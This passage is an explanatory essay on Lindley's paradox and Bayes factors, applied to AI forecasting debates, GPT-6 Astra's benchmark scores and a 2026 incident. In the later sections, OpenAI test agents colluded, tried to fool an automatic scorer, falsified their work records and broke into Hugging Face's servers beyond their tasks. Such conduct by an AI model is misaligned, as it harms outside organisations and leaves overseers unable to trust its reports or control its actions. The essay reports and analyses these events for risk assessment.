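This is a harmonic average, which is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. The quantity 1/λ(θ) measures how much better θ fits the data than θ₀ does. At z = 1.96, it exceeds 1 only when θ is within 3.92 standard errors of θ₀, on the same side as the data. A moderately wide prior puts much of its weight in that range, while a very wide prior puts almost none there.

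| r | Weight on values that fit better than θ₀ | Their average 1/λ | Average 1/λ of the rest | BF₀₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 3.39 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 15% | 4.16 | 0.038 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.56% | 4.15 | 0.0035 | 14.7 |

For the last row the average is

0.0156 × 4.15 + 0.9844 × 0.0035 ≈ 0.068

and 1 / 0.068 is 14.7. The good sub-hypotheses fit about as well as they did at r = 100. But they are now a sixtieth of the alternative, and nearly all the rest predicted a result far from the one that occurred. The square root in the formula is the continuous counterpart of the Occam factor's penalty for flexibility.

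### Whether the conflict can happen

Robert doubts that the paradox deserves the name, since p-values and Bayes factors measure different things. He also objects to holding z fixed while n grows. If H₀ is true, z stays within a few units of zero at any sample size. If H₀ is false, z grows roughly as √n, so the p-value and BF₀₁ both go to zero. A real effect that gives z = 1.96 with 100 observations should give about 19.6 with 10,000. If z is still 1.96, the measured effect is only a tenth as large as before, and H₀ has become a better explanation.

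Ormerod and colleagues agree and conclude that a true conflict becomes very improbable in large samples. They consider Bartlett's problem more serious because, in practice, people choose very wide priors when they want to seem neutral. A test with such a prior can have almost no chance of detecting a real effect.

Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, go further and consider philosophical argument about the paradox irrelevant. Significance tests and Bayes factors both reject H₀ when z² passes some limit, and they differ only in where the limit is. On this view, Lindley's Bayesian is using a significance test with a level that falls as the data accumulate. A Bayes factor of 1 corresponds to a significance level of 24% when r is 1, 3.1% when r is 100 and 0.24% when r is 10,000.

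That removes the mystery, but someone still has to choose the limit, and the choice depends on what the test is for.

### Spanos's criticism and Robert's rebuttal

The econometrician Aris Spanos argued in 2013 that the paradox counts against Bayes factors. In his example, which Robert discusses, the point hypothesis is that an event has a probability of 0.2. The p-value is 0.0027, but the Bayes factor with a uniform prior favours 0.2 by a factor of 8.1. Spanos objected that the data support other values better than 0.2, so a method that yields evidence for 0.2 must be misleading.

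Robert answers that those other values were chosen from the data and would differ in another sample, whereas 0.2 was chosen in advance for a reason. In almost any sample, some value fits better than the true one, so finding a better-fitting value cannot refute the hypothesis. He is right about that, but Bartlett's version of Spanos's complaint still has some force. The 8.1 comes from comparing 0.2 with a rival under which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that comparison matters only as far as the rival is worth considering.

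Spanos's remedy is to keep the p-value and then ask how large a departure from H₀ the data warrants, using a measure that he and the philosopher Deborah Mayo call severity. The claim that the true departure exceeds a given size has severity 90% if the observed z is larger than 90% of the values one would get if the departure were exactly that size. At z = 1.96, the largest departure that can be claimed with this severity is 0.68 standard errors, which is 0.068σ with 100 observations and 0.0068σ with 10,000. This addresses the sample-size problem because the same p-value warrants a smaller claim when the sample is larger.

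However, severity does not give a probability for either hypothesis or a factor by which to update one's odds. Robert's main criticism is that users must choose the 90% figure and then decide whether 0.0068σ is large enough to matter. The second decision requires a view about the consequences of being wrong, and he thinks Spanos relies on one without admitting it.

### Discovery claims in physics

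Some statisticians dismiss the paradox because they believe no point hypothesis is exactly true. Cousins, a particle physicist, replies that his colleagues do believe some point hypotheses. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, implies that certain decays never happen or happen far too rarely to observe. For proton decay, the one known mechanism within the theory is suppressed by a factor of about 10⁻¹⁸⁷.

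He says the paradox arises when the measurement error is much larger than the range of values that H₀ allows and much smaller than the range that H₁ allows. The source of the precision doesn't matter, so the paradox can arise even when the sample size n can't be specified.

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery at five standard deviations (5σ), a p-value of about 0.0000003. Two teams at the CERN laboratory announced the particle later identified as the Higgs boson at about that level in 2012. The threshold dates from the 1960s, when physicists searched so many graphs for bumps that they kept finding impressive ones by chance. It also protects against Lindley's paradox. Demortier and Lyons calculated that, with a flat prior, a 5σ result favours H₁ unless the prior's range is more than about 670,000 times the measurement error. At 3σ, the limit is only about 226 times the error.

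Cousins worked on an experiment that looked for a forbidden decay of a particle called the kaon. Its proposal aimed at a precision of about one decay in 10¹². He gave a new force a probability of about 1%, and thought its effect might be as large as one in 10⁸, so the prior was some 10,000 times as wide as the error. With a bell-shaped prior, BF₀₁ is then roughly

at 4σ: 10,000 × 0.00034 ≈ 3.4, in favour of no new force

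at 5σ: 10,000 × 0.0000037 ≈ 0.037, or 27 in favour of a new force

A 5σ signal would have raised his probability that the force exists from 1% to only about 21%. Decay rates cannot be negative, and restricting the prior to positive rates doubles the Bayes factor for the force, which raises his probability to 35%. He would therefore have had good reason to ask for more than 5σ. He calls it a myth that experienced physicists apply the threshold automatically.

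Cousins prefers to publish the p-value with the measured effect size and its uncertainty, and let readers combine them with their own prior beliefs. The evidence is then not reported on a common scale. Two readers can reach different Bayes factors from the same paper, and 5σ in one experiment need not be as much evidence as 5σ in another. Cousins admits that the situation is unsatisfactory.

### Priors that avoid the problem

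Bartlett suggested letting the prior narrow as the sample grows, with τ proportional to 1/√n. This keeps r constant, so the Bayes factor depends only on z. The statistician David Cox defended the idea, arguing that people usually test a point hypothesis only when the serious alternatives lie near it. But under this rule, someone's stated belief about nature depends on how many measurements they plan to take. Cousins also finds Cox's defence unconvincing for physics, where searches routinely cover ranges thousands of times wider than the measurement error.

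Jeffreys proposed setting τ equal to σ, which gives the prior as much information as a single observation. Then r equals n. This stops anyone from choosing a width to suit a conclusion, but it makes a belief about the world depend on the precision of an instrument. It also requires a definite n, and a modern physics result combines so many kinds of event and calibration that nobody can say what one observation is.

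Ormerod and colleagues make the priors under both hypotheses increasingly diffuse, at rates that make the troublesome terms cancel. They call the results "cake priors" because users can have their cake and eat it, getting both a diffuse prior and a sensible answer. For a large sample and one extra parameter, BF₀₁ is about √n × exp(−z²/2), which is again 14.7 at z = 1.96 and n = 10,000. Cake priors therefore solve Bartlett's problem but leave Lindley's paradox, which Ormerod and colleagues consider harmless. However, the limiting priors don't represent anyone's beliefs, and a formula sets the size of the penalty.

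Robert proposed another approach in 1993, which leaves the prior wide and compensates by giving H₀ a lower starting probability. Villa and Walker object that as the prior's width goes to infinity, the starting probability of H₀ goes to zero but its final probability does not, even though no evidence can raise a probability of zero. They conclude that the width must be finite. They would derive it from the rate at which the researcher is willing to reject a true H₀. This makes the Bayesian answer agree with a significance test by design, so it adds little to the test.

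Fowlie (2020), in *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, looks for a prior that is indifferent to sample size. With θ₀ at zero, the only candidate is proportional to 1/|θ|, which gives equal weight to every tenfold range of effect sizes. Its total weight is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. Cutting it off at a smallest and a largest effect makes it usable. The Bayes factor then stays almost constant until the sample is large enough for the data to indicate effects below the lower cutoff, after which the paradox returns. This delay may be enough for a real experiment, but the cutoffs need justification.

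The statistician José Bernardo would give up the Bayes factor. He asks only whether θ₀ is compatible with the data, using a measure that depends on z alone in large samples. His method doesn't require a positive prior probability on θ₀, but it also doesn't give the probability of θ₀. With a fixed cutoff, it rejects true point hypotheses at the same rate however much data there are.

None of these proposals makes the answer independent of how the alternative spreads its probability while still reporting the odds between the hypotheses.

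### Surprise and discrimination

The same distinction applies to AI releases. Suppose two worldviews both gave a release a probability of 2%. The release would surprise people who hold either worldview, and a 5% significance test would reject both, but the Bayes factor between them would be 0.02 / 0.02 = 1.

One can also measure surprise in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the probability. The evidence for worldview A over worldview B is the surprise under B minus the surprise under A. For this release, the surprise is 5.6 bits under each, so the difference is zero. A release with a probability of 90% under A and 9% under B has only 0.15 bits of surprise under A. People who hold A may barely notice it, but it still favours A by a factor of 10.

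Demortier and Lyons give an example from particle counting in which two results are about equally surprising under H₀ but favour opposite hypotheses. In the first case, H₀ predicts one event on average and H₁ predicts ten. The experiment records ten, which is a 5.2σ surprise under H₀, and the Bayes factor favours H₁ by more than a million to one. In the second case, the experiment runs ten times as long, so H₀ predicts 10 events and H₁ predicts 100. It records 30, which is a 5.0σ surprise under H₀, but the Bayes factor favours H₀ by about a billion to one because 30 is even further from what H₁ predicted.

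A physicist who saw 30 events would not conclude that H₀ is true. Demortier and Lyons suggest that when both hypotheses fit the data badly, the experimenter should suspect a third hypothesis or an error in the model. Ormerod and colleagues similarly note that preferring one of two models does not mean endorsing it. A release that was very unlikely under both worldviews is likewise a reason to look for a sub-hypothesis that neither includes.

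AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came close to an example of Lindley's paradox. Superforecasters had given it a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%. A 5% significance threshold would reject the superforecasters' forecast and keep the experts', as though the result had shown which group was right. But the Bayes factor in the experts' favor was only 3.7, and the result had badly surprised both groups.

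Surprises are also easy to find, because companies report many test scores with each new system. If 20 independent scores each have a 5% chance of looking surprising, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Someone who picks out a surprising score after the release has learned little about how fast AI is advancing, and even less about which worldview is right.

### A sharp forecast of AI progress

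The paradox applies almost literally when one side in an AI debate makes a sharp forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the next system will score exactly on trend, apart from measurement error. A critic thinks progress could stall or leap, and spreads probability over scores with a standard deviation ten times the measurement error. The score comes in 1.96 standard errors above trend. The critic can correctly say that a significance test rejects the trend forecast at the 5% level. But with r at 100, the Bayes factor is 1.5 in the forecaster's favour, because the critic put most of the probability on scores much further from the trend.

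The Bayes factor depends on how the critic spreads probability over possible departures, just as it depended on the probability of early failure under the worried worldview in the earlier dispute. If the critic had expected only modest departures, with a standard deviation equal to the measurement error, the same score would have favoured the critic by a factor of 1 / 0.54, or about 1.8.

### Two diffuse worldviews

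Most arguments between worried and unworried people do not have a sharp forecast on either side. Suppose that both worldviews centre their predictions on the trend, one with a prior standard deviation of 10 standard errors and the other with 12. Their values of r are 100 and 144. The Bayes factor for the narrower worldview is the ratio of two normal densities:

√(145 / 101) × exp(−(z²/2) × (1/101 − 1/145))

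At z = 1.96, the Bayes factor for the narrower worldview over the wider one is 1.19. Even a release 20 standard errors above trend gives only 0.66, which favours the wider worldview by a factor of 1.5. The same release would favour the wider worldview over a forecast that it would fall exactly on trend by a factor with more than 80 digits.

The two penalties for diffuseness nearly cancel. Making both priors ten times as wide would change the factor at z = 1.96 only from 1.19 to 1.20. Bartlett's problem therefore disappears as long as the ratio of the two widths stays the same, but it returns if one worldview is far more diffuse than the other. If the priors have standard deviations of 10 and 100 standard errors, a release at z = 1.96 favours the narrower worldview by a factor of 14.7 / 1.5, or about 9.8. The factor is this large, even though neither worldview is sharp, because their predictions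 overlap much less.

Lindley's H₀ also has a special status that worldviews lack, because someone chose θ₀ before seeing the data and gave it a lump of probability that no neighbouring value receives. The worried and unworried worldviews contain many of the same paces of progress but weight them differently, so Cousins's three scales do not have the ordering the paradox requires. When Demortier and Lyons widened H₀ from a point to an interval, the paradox disappeared in one version of the test, but only once the interval was about as wide as the range under H₁. It remained in another version, which averaged the p-value over the interval.

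### Why releases are not a growing sample

Lindley's result requires r to grow without limit, and r grows because each new observation is independent given θ. AI releases are few, and they depend on one another because they share causes such as training methods.

Suppose that any two releases' departures from the trend have a correlation of 0.3. Then n releases are worth only

n / (1 + 0.3(n − 1))

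independent ones. Ten are worth 2.7, a hundred are worth 3.3, and no number is worth more than 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. If τ equals σ, r cannot exceed 3.3, far below the 42 at which a result at z = 1.96 begins to favour the point hypothesis. Physicists meet a similar limit. Cousins notes that errors in calibrating a detector eventually stop shrinking, after which more data add little.

So a long series of AI releases will not produce Lindley's reversal through sample size alone, but a wide enough prior still can. In this example, if a critic of the trend forecast set τ at ten times σ, r would be 333 after many releases, and a result at z = 1.96 would favour the trend forecast by a Bayes factor of 2.7.

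## GPT-6 Astra and the agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that takes many actions towards a goal with little human help. In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. OpenAI has since replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

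Astra is mainly evidence about the pace of AI progress, while the break-in is evidence about how AI systems behave when their developers' controls fail, which is closer to what worried and unworried people disagree about. Nobody seems to have published a probability for such an event beforehand, so people can argue about how strong this evidence is but cannot calculate it.

### GPT-6 Astra on different measures

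Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently grown by 14 or 15 points a year. Growth at that rate from GPT-5's score would reach 165 or 166 by early September 2026. Astra scored 167, one or two months ahead of the trend.

Astra looks far more startling on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to discover by exploring. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best score from a leading AI model was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7%.

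| Measure | Comparison | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 165–166 (trend from GPT-5) | 167 |
| OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model) | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.16% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (best score, March 2026) | 62.7% |

The OSWorld figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which adds that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task where the earlier model needed 75.

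Even the change since March can be described in several ways. Astra's score was 125 times the best score in March, but the shortfall from a perfect score fell only by a factor of 2.7, from 99.5 points to 37.3. Astra's score was roughly double the best score in July.

The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI based its claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the higher score. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached AGI.

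OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July by enabling two settings, as *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes. On the standard harness, Astra's own score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. The difference between March's 0.50% and September's 99.9% reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model.

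### A steady trend and a sudden jump

A steady rise in ability can produce a sudden jump on a hard test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability grows by 15 points a year and that each point doubles a model's odds of solving a puzzle. A model that solves 0.5% of the puzzles has odds of 1 to 199. Six months add 7.5 points and multiply those odds by about 181:

181 / 199 = 0.91, or a success rate of 48%

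Six months later the rate is 99.4%, and six months before the start it was 0.003%. Someone who watched only this test would see almost no success for years and then a sudden jump to a nearly perfect score, although ability grew at the same rate throughout.

Astra's jump may be of this kind, or Astra may have gained a new skill that an average over many benchmarks hides. A score of 167 is compatible with both explanations. ARC Prize calls the result a "noticeable step-function change" and describes how Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, in a shorthand it made up as it played.

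One result did contradict a prediction by ARC Prize, which had expected before launching the benchmark that AI would keep needing many more actions than people to solve an unfamiliar game. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is a good reason to revise one's views about how AI learns, but it doesn't refute either risk worldview, because the prediction came from the benchmark's designers.

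A Bayes factor between two worldviews compares the probability of the same description of the evidence under each. If a worried person cites a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% and an unworried person cites a score two points above trend, they may appear to disagree about how surprising Astra was even if they agree on every probability.

### Forecasts made before the release

Two well-known accounts of the future of AI appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI that automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate and superior species.

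Although these worldviews differ enormously, the two sides published a joint essay later in 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI could outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and they named ARC-AGI-3, which had not yet launched. Neither side's case depended on that benchmark staying hard. "Could" is not a probability, so their statement does not yield a Bayes factor, but it gives neither side grounds to treat Astra's score as strong evidence against the other.

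The joint essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where several participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same trouble in 2021.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with AI 2027 about what benchmark scores mean. They think an AI can do superbly on a test of software engineering and still be unable to replace a software engineer, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but treats it as smaller, and it takes some tests of AI research as important evidence that this research will soon be automated. On either view, what companies manage to do with Astra is a better test than its scores.

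Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had also told readers, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that if disappointment with GPT-5 had nudged them towards the normal-technology view, they might have misunderstood that view. It is consistent with this to say that a strong release should not count much against the view either.

The AI 2027 scenario is easier to check because it gives dates and quantities. According to a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, the AI 2027 team estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as the scenario. The extra speed that AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what the team had predicted. These estimates are stronger evidence against the scenario's particular path than against the team's worldview, because in late 2025 its members' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can do were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The published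 scenario was one of the faster sub-hypotheses within that worldview.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed a panel in April and May 2026. It asked for the longest task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Their median dates for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, were also similar, at 2050 and 2047 respectively.

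The institute sorted the panel by expertise and forecasting record, not by views on risk. Experts were more worried than superforecasters in its 2022 tournament, but the 2026 groups may not differ in the same way. Without separate risk estimates from these groups, we can't conclude from their agreement that worried and unworried people have similar expectations about near-term progress.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

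*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the July break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, the organisation named in the 2023 crux, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

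About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week and organised large joint projects to cheat. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, so they didn't need to steal them. But they believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained by cheating. They also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained some small falsification.

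The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The later compromise of OpenAI's own systems was outside their scope. Their account of the motive is therefore a judgement based on a large but incomplete record.

People can reasonably draw different conclusions from that motive. One reader of Cotra's essay on the incident suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and hiding information helped. This explains the agents' interest in the scorer well, but it explains less well why some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Even if the agents only wanted to pass the test, the break-in shows that an ordinary aim can lead agents to deceive their overseers and attack outsiders, which is much of what people worried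 about AI had warned about.

### What each side expected of AI conduct

In the joint essay from 2025, both sides also expected AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests would miss, and wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. An unworried person who held this view could not have been very surprised that agents cheated during testing. Misbehaviour alone therefore does little to favour the AI 2027 worldview over the normal-technology one, though it does count against the view that companies had already solved alignment.

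The two sides disagreed more about control, meaning safeguards that limit what an AI can do, regardless of its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think these safeguards can manage much of the risk. The AI 2027 authors agree about weaker systems but expect safeguards to fail once AI is far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the original normal-technology essay, rejects the claim that control without alignment is enough.

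In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. It argues that known safeguards would have prevented the break-in and that OpenAI had not used them. If so, the event hardly tests the disagreement about control. Let N mean that a company neglects known safeguards, and let B mean that its agents break out. Under either worldview,

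P(B) = P(N) × P(B | N) + P(not N) × P(B | not N)

The worldviews differ most over the last term, the chance that capable agents escape from a company that has taken proper precautions. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, the July break-in belongs to the first term. A similar break-in at a company that had adopted the known safeguards would be much stronger evidence for the worried side.

The first term can still favour one worldview if the two give different probabilities to neglect. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing AI, as opposed to deploying it widely, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. These errors count against their original view, but nobody can say by how much, because neither side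 had estimated how likely companies were to be careless.

Worried people did not foresee the details either. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, who took part in the 2021 conversation between Christiano and Yudkowsky, lists five things she had been wrong about:

- the number of agents involved
- how much they communicated
- what they were trying to achieve
- their willingness to make sacrifices for one another
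- their efforts to falsify records

She held these mistaken beliefs at the start of the investigation, when she already knew that an attack had happened. She says the attack was far more severe than she expected. Her surprise gives her good reason to change her mind about how AI agents behave, but it does not show that a rival worldview predicted the attack better.

### Two readings of an early warning

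The agents were easy to catch, which Narayanan and Kapoor take as support for their "continuity hypothesis", the idea that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still far from causing serious harm. They point to the fierce public reaction and say that their framework will now be tested by whether companies change what they do.

Another explanation, from Cotra, is that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not human investigators. She thinks they could easily have been harder to catch if they had tried to fool people. Future groups of agents might hide better, and companies might fix only the visible problems, so the next warning could be less clear or might not come. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues with similar alarm that people are losing control of AI agents.

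The continuity hypothesis requires most dangerous behaviour to be detected early, and one well-publicised case cannot establish that. Undetected cases do not enter the record, so the record always overstates how often misbehaviour is detected. A search designed to find hidden misbehaviour would be better evidence, particularly if outsiders chose where to look. Cotra fears that later systems will be better at concealment, but the July agents do not confirm that forecast either.

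Some commentators object to treating the break-in as evidence about AI motives. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that OpenAI neglected basic engineering practice, and that talk of autonomous AI conveniently shifts the blame. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident", which means a failure that a complex system makes almost inevitable.

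Khlaaf may be entirely right about the blame, but weak safeguards explain only how the agents were able to get out, not why hundreds of them then worked together on an attack. An engineer may be able to prevent the next break-in without knowing why they did this. Anyone estimating the risk from much more capable agents needs to know, because what those agents try to do will matter more if safeguards become harder to maintain.

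The public response is also evidence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share defensive tools, after Hugging Face found that it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI later disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a system for reporting them. We would expect such steps under a worldview in which society adapts, but also under many versions of the worried worldview, in which people respond too slowly.

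### The 2023 crux after the break-ins

The dangerous-capabilities crux from the 2023 study requires METR or a similar project to conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR staff investigated the break-in, which happened in real conditions, but the main findings of their August report do not include that conclusion.

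The agents came closest in acquiring resources. According to 80,000 Hours, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. But this was temporary use of someone else's machines, which is still some way from securing the resources a model would need to keep itself running.

The evidence on the other two abilities is weaker. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that shared messages, cheated and tampered with records, which is different from setting up working copies of themselves elsewhere. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and the attack then wound down. Some agents ended their own runs early to help the group. This doesn't rule out that a model can avoid deactivation, but the crux is met only if evaluators conclude that it can.

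This evidence leaves the crux, as written, unresolved, though it may be resolved before 2030. In August 2026 Cotra thought that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. That would be much closer to what the crux describes, although an operation that depends on the company's own computers might not count as surviving outside a controlled environment.

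The crux is also the only question on which stated forecasts would support a Bayes factor. In 2023 the median probability of a yes was 25% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. Both groups would presumably give higher probabilities now, and the sceptics have more room to rise. A yes in 2027 would therefore favour the concerned group by less than the 2023 forecasts imply.

The crux covers only what models can do, and a model might have all three abilities without ever using them against its developers. The July agents had not shown all three, but they did act against their developers' wishes. Someone whose worry depends on what AI systems will try to do could reasonably have updated more on the break-in than they would on later learning that a model has all three abilities.

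### Risk estimates published after the break-ins

Nobody seems to have published a probability of catastrophe from before the break-ins alongside one revised to account for them. Several numbers that appeared in the following months could be mistaken for such revisions.

Cotra writes in her essay that, compared with the cheating people knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how severe the behaviour was, on a scale from ordinary cheating to takeover. She does not give a probability of takeover.

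*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports a survey of AI researchers that appeared in September 2026. The median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The summer's break-in can't have caused that rise, because the 1,580 researchers gave their answers in December 2024, about 19 months before it. The mean rose less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only some of them change their answers.

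Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, compares two estimates published after the break-in. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that uses AI systems as forecasters, put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. Anything that kills everyone by 2036 also kills a billion people by 2050, so Hubinger's estimate for the broader event must be more than twice the project's. This gap remained after the same summer of news, and the figures don't show how much either source had changed its estimate.

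The project may be more useful for future incidents. It also forecasts smaller disasters, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which Harford notes people can observe. If worried and unworried forecasters each gave probabilities for the same events in advance, people could calculate a Bayes factor after the next serious incident, which nobody can do for July.

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result is also not a risk estimate, because someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 2% chance might support a slowdown, while someone at 20% might oppose one because they expect it to fail or to help a more reckless developer.
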